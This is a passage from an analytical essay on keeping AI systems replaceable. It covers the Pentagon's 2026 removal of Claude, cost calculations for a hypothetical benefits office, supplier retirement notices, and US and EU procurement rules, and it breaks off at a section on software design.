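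Approvals were slower. Kahn called software changes in the department "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. The department had to put every replacement through security reviews before using it on a classified system, and it had to remove Claude separately from each place it was used. If the department had cleared a second model while the first was still in use, much of this work would have been done before the six months began.

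Workflows also took time to replace. According to one of Reuters' sources, Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of Maven. A program written with Claude Code can keep running without Claude, but a prompt written for Claude needs another model, which may interpret it differently. The benefits office would face the same problem with its sixty-sentence prompt.

Some staff went back to doing the work by hand. One official said that people were using Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets that Claude used to do. The official considered this wasteful, but it worked. The department was lucky that most of these users had relied on Claude for two years at most and still knew the older way.

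Retraining is probably the hardest part to measure, because nobody records when users have learned which of the new model's answers to distrust. People who use a model for months learn which prompts fail and which answers need a second look. Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made new ones, and expected the risk to be greatest for expert users, who had built the most elaborate workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best.

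This was still fast for a department with a 60-year-old contract management system. But Claude had been in use for only about two years, the president had publicly ordered its removal, and large AI companies were competing for the work. Few institutions could put that much pressure on their staff and suppliers. The politics also slowed the work, since some users delayed in the hope of a settlement. The case is therefore a poor guide to how long an ordinary replacement would take.

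The replacement was easier in one respect than it will be for many customers, because Claude kept working throughout and the department could compare the old and new models on the same work for months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude. In March he spoke of "productive conversations" about a smooth transition, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). A customer whose supplier goes bankrupt or retires a model at short notice may not have time to compare models this way.

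### Whether the replacements work as well

The department has not published any comparison of its systems' performance before and after the change. The available opinions come mostly from people with something at stake. Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic and was responsible for the move, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. The contractor who complained to Reuters in the spring called Claude "the best" and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. That contractor was describing earlier versions and had to do some of the work of replacing Claude.

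Sankar's statement that operations did not suffer also calls for some caution, because Palantir supplied the platform and sells the ability to switch models, which Sankar said has been driving its commercial growth. Even if no mission failed, analysts may have worked more slowly or missed more. To find out, the department would have to compare the old and new models' errors on the same intelligence reports, and it may have done so in secret.

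One anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. A better model would not have fixed either problem, so the difference doesn't show that Claude is the better model. People comparing two systems at work easily attribute to the model differences caused by the software around it.

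### Relying on one model

Michael said in September that, regardless of what happened with Anthropic, it had been a mistake for the department to be "solely reliant on one model", because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. This is more credible than most official statements because he was criticising the department's own earlier conduct, although the criticism also helps to justify the change. He had already said in March that the department needed redundancy and should offer every supplier the same terms.

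Using several suppliers protects a customer well if one model falls behind or one company fails, but less well if the suppliers share an objection. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company would seek the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as Anthropic, and more than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar ones. OpenAI first accepted the department's terms and then, after a backlash, added limits on surveillance. If the department had used both OpenAI and Anthropic from the start, it might have had the same argument with both at once.

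Maven's users can now choose among several models, but they still do so on Palantir's platform, and the company's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion. To replace that platform, the department would have to move its data connections and workflows and retrain its users, all at the same time. The 2026 removal of one model did not test whether the department could do this.

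## Deciding how much replaceability to pay for

The Pentagon would have had an easier year if it had cleared a second model before it needed one, but it would have been paying for that model while the first still worked well. Any institution that builds on AI faces a similar choice. Paying extra to keep a system replaceable buys the right to switch cheaply later, much like a financial option, which lets its holder buy or sell something in the future at a price fixed now. The holder pays for the option at the start and loses that money if the option never proves useful.

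### The sum for the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office can choose between two designs for its letter-sorter. In the direct design, the contractor builds everything around one model, and replacing that model later costs £2.0 million, counting staff time and errors. The replaceable design costs £0.5 million more at the start and £0.1 million more each year, for work that includes building a common interface and keeping a set of test letters up to date. With this design, replacing the model costs £0.5 million.

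Over five years, the office pays an extra £1.0 million for the replaceable design and saves £1.5 million each time it replaces the model. The design pays for itself if

expected number of replacements × 1.5 > 1.0

which means more than 0.67 replacements in five years, or about a 13% chance each year.

The direct design may also make the office wait longer for improvements. Suppose the current model sorts 97% of 4,000 daily letters correctly and a better one would sort 98.5%. The better model would avoid 60 errors a day, each of which takes £40 of staff time, and so save £0.6 million over 250 working days a year. If the direct design delays that model by nine months, the office loses £0.45 million in savings. Each replacement under the replaceable design then saves £1.95 million, and the threshold falls to 0.51 replacements, or about 10% a year.

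These figures are invented, and a real office would have to guess most of them too. Its contractor can quote for the extra building work and the upkeep. But nobody knows either switching cost until someone has replaced a model, and the low one deserves more suspicion because it comes from whoever is selling the replaceable design. The length of the delay, the value of the improvement and the number of replacements are also guesses. Some of them matter a lot:

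| Assumption | Extra cost of the replaceable design | Saving per replacement | Yearly chance of replacement at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures, without delay | £1.0m | £1.5m | 13% |
| Starting figures, with delay | £1.0m | £1.95m | 10% |
| Switching in the replaceable design really costs £1.2m | £1.0m | £0.8m | 25% |
| Switching in the direct design really costs £3.0m | £1.0m | £2.5m | 8% |
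| The system is a pilot and runs for two years | £0.7m | £1.5m | 23% |
| The system runs for ten years | £1.5m | £1.5m | 10% |

The last four rows leave out the cost of delay. Discounting future money at 5% a year makes little difference, raising the first threshold to about 14%.

For a rented model, the office should estimate routine successions separately from changes of supplier, which are rarer and cost more. If each model lasts 22 months, as Claude Opus 3 did, the office will have to replace its model two or three times in five years. At £2.0 million each, two replacements would cost £4.0 million in the direct design, compared with £2.0 million in the replaceable design, including the extra cost of making it replaceable. But a successor from the same supplier often accepts the same requests, so the office might be able to adopt it in the direct design for much less than £2.0 million.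 If each succession cost £0.8 million in the direct design and £0.4 million in the replaceable one, the replaceable design would break even after 2.5 replacements in five years, a rate that models lasting 22 months would only just reach.

The calculation also assumes that the office would replace the model under either design. That is true when a supplier retires a model, but not when a better one becomes available. If a new model would bring benefits of £1.2 million over the rest of the system's life, an office with the direct design should not spend £2.0 million to adopt it. With the replaceable design, the office would spend £0.5 million and come out £0.7 million ahead. The replaceable design is therefore worth £0.7 million in that case, not the £1.5 million difference in replacement costs.

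### How often a cheaper or better model justifies a switch

Falling prices seem like a reason to expect constant replacement of AI systems. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

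This hardly matters for the letter-sorter. The office handles about a million letters a year, so if the model costs a penny per letter, the annual bill is £10,000. Switching would cost £0.5 million, and even a free model would not save enough to cover that.

The price matters more for a system that uses a lot of computing, such as an agent that reads whole case files and costs £1.0 million a year to run. If the price fell 13-fold, the same work would cost about £77,000 a year, and the saving would repay a £0.5 million switch in under seven months. A £2.0 million switch would take more than two years to repay. But another 13-fold fall a year later could save at most £71,000 a year, too little to justify a second switch. So falling prices may give the office a reason to switch once for a given task, but probably not every year.

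The fall in cost also slows. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a performance level drops by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it and by 32% a quarter two years later. According to Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, the average comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. None of them resembles a benefits office's post. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, with yearly falls ranging from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some performance levels.

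One reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the cost of finished work, including retries, checks and a person's approval, probably falls much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. That seems right for the benefits office, which spends most of its money on people. Another reader asked how much of the decline comes from AI companies selling at a loss. If much of it does, prices could rise again, and a cheap way to replace the system would be useful to the office.

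Better models are a more likely reason to switch repeatedly. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason before answering appeared. But an office gains only from improvements that help with its own task. Halving the letter-sorter's errors again, from 1.5% to 0.75%, would save £0.3 million a year, half as much as the first halving did. That would repay a £0.5 million switch in 20 months and a £2.0 million switch in almost seven years. There is more room for improvement in drafting replies or weighing medical evidence, so systems that do such work will probably need replacing more often.

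A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a gain either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the group's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard the group expects of its employees. The office should estimate a new model's value from its own letters, and treat the published trends as a hint about when to check for a better model.

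### Faulty models and bargaining power

The calculation so far counts only the money a replacement might save. The office may also need to replace a model because it is faulty, or misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. Suppose 40 letters a day ask for emergency money and a fault sends all of them to the wrong queue. If the office can withdraw the model within a day, 40 people wait longer than they should. If withdrawal takes three months, the number rises to about 2,400, unless staff find another way to catch the letters. The office could include these delays in the calculation by putting a price on them, but the result would depend almost entirely on the price it chose for each delay.

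Another supplier's model helps only if it does not have the same fault. AI companies train their models by similar methods on much of the same text, so several models may share some faults. The office would then need a way to work without any model, which the £1.0 million in the calculation does not cover.

Dependence can also make an institution slow to accept that something is wrong. When the Post Office defended Horizon, it had criminal convictions to protect. A benefits office that would need £2.0 million and many months to replace its model has a milder version of the same problem, because any reported fault could mean a large unplanned expense.

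Replaceability also gives an office bargaining power. If an office has five years left on a system and switching would cost £2.0 million, the supplier can raise its price by up to £400,000 a year before leaving becomes cheaper than staying. If switching would cost £0.5 million, the limit is £100,000 a year. A large AI company that charges everyone the same list price is unlikely to raise it for one office. The contractor who wrote the surrounding software knows exactly how hard it would be for the office to switch, so the office may gain more from being able to replace the contractor.

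Customers have real alternatives, at least among models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another in March 2026 on a chess-style rating based on people's votes. With a gap of that size, people would prefer the top model's answer to the fourth model's about 53% of the time. But close competition also encourages suppliers to make leaving harder. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* says that when a lead in model quality is small, companies are under pressure to excel at other services, such as better integrations. These integrations are often useful, but a customer who leaves has to rebuild them.

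### Society's ability to reverse course

When thousands of institutions make this choice, they also affect how easily a society can change its mind about AI. Collingridge's dilemma concerns technology at this scale. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI worsens the dilemma because companies keep deploying it in critical services, where people may not recognise the harm until it is serious.

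Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma. Those that Genus and Stirling list from his work include keeping options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing entrenchment. He also thought that many small units leave a society more choices than a few large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. By that standard, a hundred benefits offices that use the same model through the same contractor count as one large unit.

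*Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) objects that flexibility is "not a panacea", because in practice it often shrinks to periodic evaluation. The benefits office could easily pay its £1.0 million, hold a review every spring, and never be able to act on the findings.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest loss that anyone has linked to this kind of dependence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work, pay taxes and carry out orders. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. Companies and countries that hold back from using AI lose out to competitors. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because each one can follow its instructions while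 institutions as a whole drift away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible".

Being able to swap one model for another does not solve this problem, because the work still does not go back to people. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes the term "reversibility threshold" for the point beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild lost human capacity by ordinary means. It leaves open where that point lies. Skills may also disappear earlier than expected because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, people and firms stop investing in abilities they expect AI to take over. The benefits office, for example, might struggle to recruit trainee clerks years before it had a machine that could replace them.

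*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the paper, doubts that all of humanity would lose power in this way if AI were well aligned. The people who own capital or run governments would still have money and authority, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of what was coming. The critic finds an extreme concentration of power among a few people much more plausible. The notes also argue that people would have time to understand and respond to a gradual problem, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. *Why do we need social singularity?* adds that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. Textile workers broke machines in the 1810s, and unions have already gone on strike over AI.

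The argument that society can respond as problems appear is a good reason to work on more urgent risks first. But it assumes that institutions will still be able to act on what they learn, so it also supports keeping AI removable. The point about handing over decisions is harder to answer, because if a system is better than clerks and stays that way, keeping clerks in reserve for decades is a poor use of public money. But the office cannot know this at the start, so it needs to be able to withdraw the system while it finds out.

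A society benefits from being able to reverse course on AI, but a single office gets almost none of that benefit, so it has little reason to pay for this ability out of its own budget. Governments that want it would have to fund it or require it. Requirements may not last. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to get round a limit grows with its cost.

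### The case for building around one model

A design that works with any model can rely only on features that most models share, so it may perform worse. If the replaceable letter-sorter were half a percentage point less accurate, it would make 20 more errors a day. At £40 each, those errors would cost £200,000 a year, or £1.0 million over five years. That would double the price of the replaceable design and raise the threshold from 13% to about 27% a year. An office should measure this difference before it signs anything, because even a small loss of accuracy can outweigh the building costs.

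Close integration also has benefits. A sorter connected to the case records could flag a letter about rent as the third that month from the same person. Every such connection is one more thing to rebuild or retest later, but without it the office gives up the reason for buying the system. The office might do more for claimants by spending the £1.0 million on clerks to check urgent letters instead.

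Frequent replacement is hard on caseworkers, who have to learn each new model's weaknesses, and on claimants, who suffer from its new errors. If switching is cheap, managers may be tempted to adopt every new release, even though they don't have to. A familiar model with known faults can be safer than one that scores higher but fails in ways nobody has seen yet.

These objections are strongest when the office hosts the model itself and the task is stable. DWP was still using a six-year-old model to scan its letters. If an office expects one replacement in fifteen years, the chance of replacement is about 7% a year, which is below every threshold in the table. That office should probably choose the direct design, but it would still need a way to stop using the model if it found a serious fault.

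### Adopting early or late

An office could also postpone the problem by waiting to adopt AI, but Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that waiting is dangerous for the US government. Gradual adoption gives agencies time to build expertise, test systems and develop their own tools. If they hold back, they may have to automate in a hurry after a crisis, when they are likely to cut corners. By then the systems will be more capable, so mistakes will be more dangerous, and there may be fewer suppliers to bargain with.

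Some readers of the article feared dependency more. Officials who need an AI system for their daily work may hesitate to restrict the company that makes it, and government already tolerates a lot from Microsoft because it depends on Office. These readers also objected that the article offered no evidence that gradual adoption is safer. Vaintrob accepts some of the danger and warns that steady adoption could make officials less alert to the risks or lead them to want more automation than they can safely manage. But the article argues that a government without experienced staff, or the ability to evaluate other products, is more exposed to private influence.

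The cases in earlier sections give each side some support. TSB's rush to meet a date set by its new owner weakened its testing, which is what Vaintrob fears. The Pentagon adopted AI earlier than most of the US government and came to depend on one supplier. Vaintrob's prediction about suppliers had not come true by March 2026, when four companies had nearly equal models, though that could change quickly.

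Waiting does save money on the newest abilities. At the rate Roodman and Bye found, an office that waits three months after a model first reaches a given level of performance would pay about a third of the original price. This is a reason to wait a few months for an expensive system, but not years, and the saving on a £10,000 bill is trivial.

Vaintrob's argument seems stronger than the fear of dependency for tasks that an office could stop automating tomorrow, but weaker for tasks that it could not. An office can start early with work that is easy to take back, and learn from the experience. An early adopter should also expect to pay more for replaceability than a late one, because it knows less about which supplier or design will suit it.

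### Grading systems by consequence and likelihood

An institution with fifty AI systems cannot do all of this for each one, but it can sort them with two questions. Could someone come to serious harm if the system were wrong for a week, or stopped today? And is the yearly chance of replacement above the threshold that the institution's own figures give, or above 10% if it has no figures? A rented model will usually be above it, because suppliers retire models so quickly. The benefits office might grade four of its systems like this:

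| System | Possible harm | Chance of replacement | What to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads handwriting in archived files, on a model the office hosts | Low | Low | The direct design, with copies of the data and a list of dependencies |
| Summarises staff meetings, on a rented model | Low | High | Cheap switching if the sum favours it; otherwise, accept that the tool may lapse |
| Flags letters from people at risk, on a model the office hosts | High | Low | A rehearsed way to work without the model, even if the sum does not justify cheap switching |
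| Sorts incoming letters, on a rented model | High | High | Cheap switching and a rehearsed way to work without any model |

If a system could seriously hurt someone, the office needs to be able to withdraw it, regardless of the cost calculation and however unlikely the harm seems. For the other systems, the cost calculation is a good enough guide.

A system's grade should follow the most serious decision that relies on its output, whatever the system was built for. Horizon was built to automate post office counters, but prosecutors later used its data as evidence in criminal trials. The institution therefore has to regrade a system whenever another team starts using its output. If the benefits office began reopening old claims based on what the handwriting reader found in the archive, the handwriting reader would need a higher grade from that day.

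## Writing replacement into contracts and procurement rules

The benefits office could pay for a replaceable design and still have a contractor that owns the prompts, or a model supplier that can withdraw the model with only a few weeks' warning. The office can negotiate with the contractor, which wants the job, but it will probably have to accept the model supplier's standard terms, perhaps without signing them, since the contractor may hold the account. So the office has to get most of its protection from the contractor, and it has far more leverage before signing the contract than when it wants to leave.

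### Terms to ask for

The office should own the scanned letters, the record of which queue each one went to, staff corrections, every version of the prompt, the logs and any fine-tuning examples, and it should be able to export them at any time. Otherwise a new contractor would have to recreate them, and could not recreate the logs at all. The contract also has to name a format, because otherwise the contractor could deliver five million labels as a printout. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets a sensible standard, which is that American agencies should be able to reuse data and models without paying for burdensome conversions or a second storage system. This memorandum, known as M-25-22, is the main instruction to agencies on buying AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which Russell Vought heads.

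Export rights matter throughout a contract, not just when it ends, because suppliers withdraw storage and tools as well as models. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its storage for reusable prompts, its model-testing service and its agent-building tool on November 30. Customers who kept their only copy of a prompt in that storage had just under six months to move it.

Warnings about a model's retirement go to whoever holds the account. Anthropic emails customers who are using the model, and Microsoft emails the owner of the subscription. If the contractor holds the account, the office needs a clause requiring the contractor to forward every warning within, say, two working days. The clause should also cover smaller changes. In October 2026 Anthropic released a version of its interface that rejects any request containing "temperature", a setting for how varied a model's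 answers are. Software that still sends the setting will fail when someone moves it to that version, even if the model stays the same.

A right to keep a fixed version prevents the model from changing without the office's agreement. Some model names that suppliers offer always point to a recent model. Google changed the model behind one of these, "gemini-flash-latest", in January 2026 and again in May. The contract should require the contractor to use a name that refers to one version, and to switch to a new version only after it passes the office's acceptance tests. Vought encourages agencies to ask for similar terms, including a return to the previous version if the new one performs badly.

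The office can't count on an old version as a fallback unless it keeps using that version. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, once a model is due for retirement, existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days.

The contract should set the price of transition help in advance. Suppose the office will need 150 days of the old contractor's time to hand over the code and explain it. At an agreed £800 a day, that costs £120,000. If the contract sets no rate, the contractor can charge almost as much as it would cost the office to manage alone, because by then the contractor has no future business to lose.

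Limits on price rises matter most for systems that use a lot of computing. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10, 2026 at $2 per million input tokens (the fragments of text by which suppliers charge) and doubled the price when the introductory offer ended three weeks later, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google had announced the end date, but a buyer who budgeted from the first invoice would have allowed for only half the later price. A doubling would be a nuisance for the letter-sorter, with its £10,000 bill, but for the agent that costs £1.0 million a year to run, it would cost as much as the replaceable design did over five years.

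Prices can also rise just as customers are trying to leave. For many older models on Bedrock, the model's maker may charge more during at least the last three months of the model's availability. According to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens in this period, twice its launch price.

The office also needs the right to test rival models. A contractor may claim that the logs are confidential, and some suppliers restrict using their models' answers to train competing models, so the office should have written permission to run its own letters through other models and show the results to possible bidders. American agencies must get enough access and time from suppliers to test models independently, and suppliers may not stop them from sharing the results internally. Vought also tells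 agencies to keep their test data from the supplier so that it can't tune a model to pass.

Finally, the contractor should deliver a costed exit plan before the system goes live and update it every year. The plan should cover who does each step, how long it takes, and what happens if the contractor goes out of business or won't cooperate. Someone outside the contractor should check the costs, because a contractor that wants to keep the work has a reason to exaggerate them.

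### How much warning suppliers give

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for its general models and at least three months for specialised versions, but may give only about two weeks for previews. Microsoft, which rents out models from OpenAI and others, normally sets a retirement date 18 months after launch, sends a reminder at least 60 days before that date, and allows no extensions. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months for most models launched on Bedrock since September 7, 2026, and 45 days for the rest.

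| Where the customer rents the model | Promised notice | A recent retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for general models | GPT-5: announced June 11, 2026, ends December 11 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: announced September 30, 2026, ended November 30 |
| AWS (Bedrock, older models) | Six months | Claude Sonnet 4: announced April 14, 2026, ended October 14 |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, reminder 60 days before | GPT-4.1: scheduled for October 14, 2026, 18 months after the date in its name |
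| Google (Gemini API) | Announced model by model | Gemini 2.5 Pro: announced November 2, 2026, replaced from December 1 |

The same model can last longer with one seller than with another. On April 14, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4. Its own customers lost the model on June 15, four months before Bedrock customers. But buying through a cloud company does not always give customers more time. OpenAI will keep GPT-4.1 until January 14, 2027, three months after the retirement date on Microsoft's schedule.

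None of these notice policies is as firm as a contract. In September 2024 Anthropic was promising at least six months' notice for all but its earliest models. It listed the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as active at the time, but retired it in October 2025 after 76 days' notice. OpenAI's policy is six months' notice for general models, but it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. OpenAI gives no reason on its deprecation page, and a customer complained on its forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". In AWS's London region, the published dates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet give a notice period of less than five weeks. The promised minimum was six months, though customers there may have had an earlier warning.

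Google's assurances have changed fastest. On September 18, 2026, Google told users that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice. On November 2, it gave notice that it would retire two of them, Pro and Flash. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most capable model in October, will be available for about nine weeks, with two weeks' notice of its retirement.

Google also redirects calls for these models to another model instead of letting them fail, and charges that other model's price. Microsoft does much the same for standard customers who have not switched off automatic upgrades, and on March 31, 2026 it moved users of two versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. Keeping the service running this way is convenient for a chatbot, but for the benefits office it could be worse than a failure. People would notice within the hour if the sorter stopped, but they might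 not notice that a different model was sorting the letters until urgent ones went missing. The contract should therefore require the contractor to turn off automatic replacement where the supplier allows it, and to check which model answered each request.

The notice the office needs depends on its own procedures. It would need 70 days, ten more than Anthropic promises, if its contractor took a week to pass on the warning, testing a successor took three weeks, correcting the prompt took two, and the security and data protection reviews took four. The office could rent the model from a seller that gives six months' notice, start testing successors before any warning arrives, or get a second model approved in advance. Microsoft's separate service for the US government gives customers even less time to compare models, because it usually offers one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day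 overlap.

The recommended successor may also be unusable for reasons other than quality. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer who had to process data in Canada reported that the suggested replacements seemed to be available only through American, European or global locations. A buyer who must process data in a particular country needs a contract that applies this requirement to successors too.

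### American procurement rules

M-25-22 binds most federal agencies and affects suppliers through the contracts they sign. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and to older contracts when an agency extends them. It covers hosted models whether the agency buys them directly or a contractor buys them on its behalf. The exemptions include AI that a contractor uses incidentally and common commercial products with built-in AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

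The memorandum also exempts intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system. Its rules would therefore mostly not have covered Claude's use on classified military networks, the clearest recent example of dependence on one model.

Agencies must include terms that protect them from lock-in, but Vought leaves the choice of terms largely to them. Vought suggests terms covering knowledge transfer, portable data and models, rights to code and models produced under the contract, and clear licensing and prices, but does not set a minimum notice period, cap price rises or require a costed exit plan. Agencies should decide in advance, "where practicable", what would make them stop using a system. They should also arrange the transfer of data as soon as they decide not to extend a contract. That is late to start, and if a model is retired or a supplier collapses, the agency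 may never have made such a decision.

Under one provision, agencies are supposed to ensure that the components needed to run an AI system remain available for as long as necessary, but no company in the table above promises this in its standard policy. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to some customers after a model's shutdown, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's maker, so a large agency might be able to buy an exception. Otherwise, the agency would need a model it can host itself.

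A July 2025 executive order on political bias in language models added a contract term that makes the supplier pay decommissioning costs if an agency ends the contract because the supplier broke it and failed to fix the breach. In December 2025, OMB followed with memorandum M-26-04, which supplements M-25-22. Most replacements aren't caused by a supplier's breach, and the agency still pays for those.

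The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing contracts for federal agencies, has been trying to write a standard clause for its AI contracts. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), would have required officials to include the clause in every one. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the draft covered intellectual property, data use and how suppliers manage changes, and it would have overridden suppliers' commercial terms.

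Suppliers objected, and GSA published a narrower version on June 17, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The new version applies only where a large language model processes government data. The law firm PilieroMazza considers the duties on contractors that are still covered far more detailed and enforceable than before. The clause would cover a hosted model that reads citizens' letters, and the prime contractor would be responsible even if another company supplied the model. The clause was still a proposal that month, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), so an agency that wants these protections now has to negotiate them itself.

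### European rules and the NIST framework

Since September 12, 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers in the EU a right to leave providers of "data processing services", mainly cloud computing and online software. A customer can be required to give no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible, and the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve data. Providers may charge no more for switching than it costs them, and from January 12, 2027 they may not charge for it at all.

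Hosted AI models fit the Data Act's definition fairly well, although the Act does not name them, because customers reach them over a network and share computing power that expands on demand. A customer could export its inputs and outputs, which should include its prompts. The provider can keep anything protected as intellectual property or a trade secret, which would normally include the model. The Act also does not stop a provider from retiring a model.

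Services built mostly to one customer's specifications are exempt from some of these duties, including the ban on switching charges. The letter-sorter could well be one of them, so a similar benefits office in Europe might be able to leave its model supplier for free but still have to pay to leave its contractor. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules further for some custom-made services and smaller providers, so buyers should check the text in force when they sign.

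The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires more planning, but it applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. Since January 17, 2025, they have needed an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must document their exit plans, test them sufficiently, review them periodically and identify alternatives. The contract must include an adequate transition period during which the supplier continues to provide the service.

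DORA defines technology services broadly enough to include a hosted model. A bank would probably need an exit strategy for a model that screens payments for fraud, but not for one that summarises meetings. The law does not specify how long an adequate transition is. A bank should check, before a regulator does, whether its plan assumes more time than its model supplier promises, such as six months when the supplier promises 60 days.

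The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary unless a contract or another rule adopts it. It recommends that organisations have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely and assign responsibility for replacing or switching off a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use. It also recommends contingency plans for failures in high-risk AI from outside suppliers, so it applies to hosted models. The framework sets no deadlines or minimum score for compliance, so it is more useful as a checklist for drafting a contract than as a standard to enforce in court.

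If the imagined benefits office is in Britain, none of these rules binds it directly, but it can still copy them. DORA's requirement for tested plans and a transition period would work as an ordinary contract term, and so would the Data Act's deadlines for returning data.

### What a contract cannot secure

Even if the office could export every letter, label and prompt, a new model would not necessarily treat an ambiguous letter about a funeral as the old one did. Fine-tuning does not solve this problem. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same day as the models they are based on, so a right to the model that the office paid to adapt may be useless without the original. The most useful substitute is a log of what the old model did with each letter, which is a good reason for the office to insist on owning the logs.

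Suppliers can refuse terms or charge for them. If the contractor wanted another £0.1 million for the exit terms, the replaceable design would cost £1.1 million extra over five years. It would then pay for itself only if the yearly chance of replacement were at least about 15%, up from 13%. The extra £0.1 million is probably worth paying if the model is rented. A guarantee that a large AI company will keep one model running for five years could cost far more, if the company would sell such a guarantee at all.

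Small buyers have little influence over large suppliers, who also negotiate together. *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), for example, came from the Coalition for Government Procurement, an association whose members make a significant share of sales through GSA's contracts. Public offices could also buy jointly, though they would then tend to depend on the same supplier. An office buying alone can still choose between sellers by how much notice they give before retiring a model, and avoid long contracts and minimum spending commitments. It can also make its contractor responsible for moving to a new model before the old one stops.

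There is little public evidence on whether institutions have exit plans or whether those plans work when needed. Generous exit terms did not stop TSB from rushing its move, and modernisation of most of GAO's ten critical systems was still unfinished long after agencies had written plans for it. An exit plan is narrower than a modernisation plan, and a contract can require the supplier to do its part. The institution must still do the rest, so whoever signs the contract should check that it has the budget and staff to leave.

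## Designing a system so that its parts can be changed

A contract can give the benefits office the right to replace its model, but the design of the software determines how much work the replacement takes. The main principle for making software parts easy to change comes from a 1972 paper by Parnas. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* compares two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules, or separate parts. The program takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end until every word has come first, and lists all the resulting lines alphabetically.

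Most programmers would have divided the program by the order of the work, with one module to read the lines, another to shift the words, and others to sort and print. These modules all use the same tables in memory, so each one depends on the tables' layout. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision from the rest. Only the storage module contains the code for how lines are stored, and the other modules get the characters they need by calling it. Parnas listed five changes that an owner might later want, and each affects only one module in his design. In the conventional design, a new input format also affects only one module, but a new way of storing characters affects all of them.

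The two versions can run identically, so the benefits office could not tell them apart in a supplier's demonstration and would notice the difference only when it paid for a change.

Parnas called this approach information hiding and recommended starting with a list of difficult design decisions and those likely to change. It is easy to hide too little. Parnas himself specified that his shifting module would produce its results in a particular order, which the rest of the program did not need and which ruled out some other designs. By Hyrum's law, somebody would soon have depended on that order.

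The choice of model belongs near the top of the benefits office's list of things likely to change, since a rented model may last less than two years. Queues change when managers reorganise teams, rules change with the law, and the claimants' database may change once in twenty years. If the office simply divided the system into the steps of handling a letter, from scanning to sorting to filing, every step could come to depend on one model's peculiarities.

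### Where to put each part

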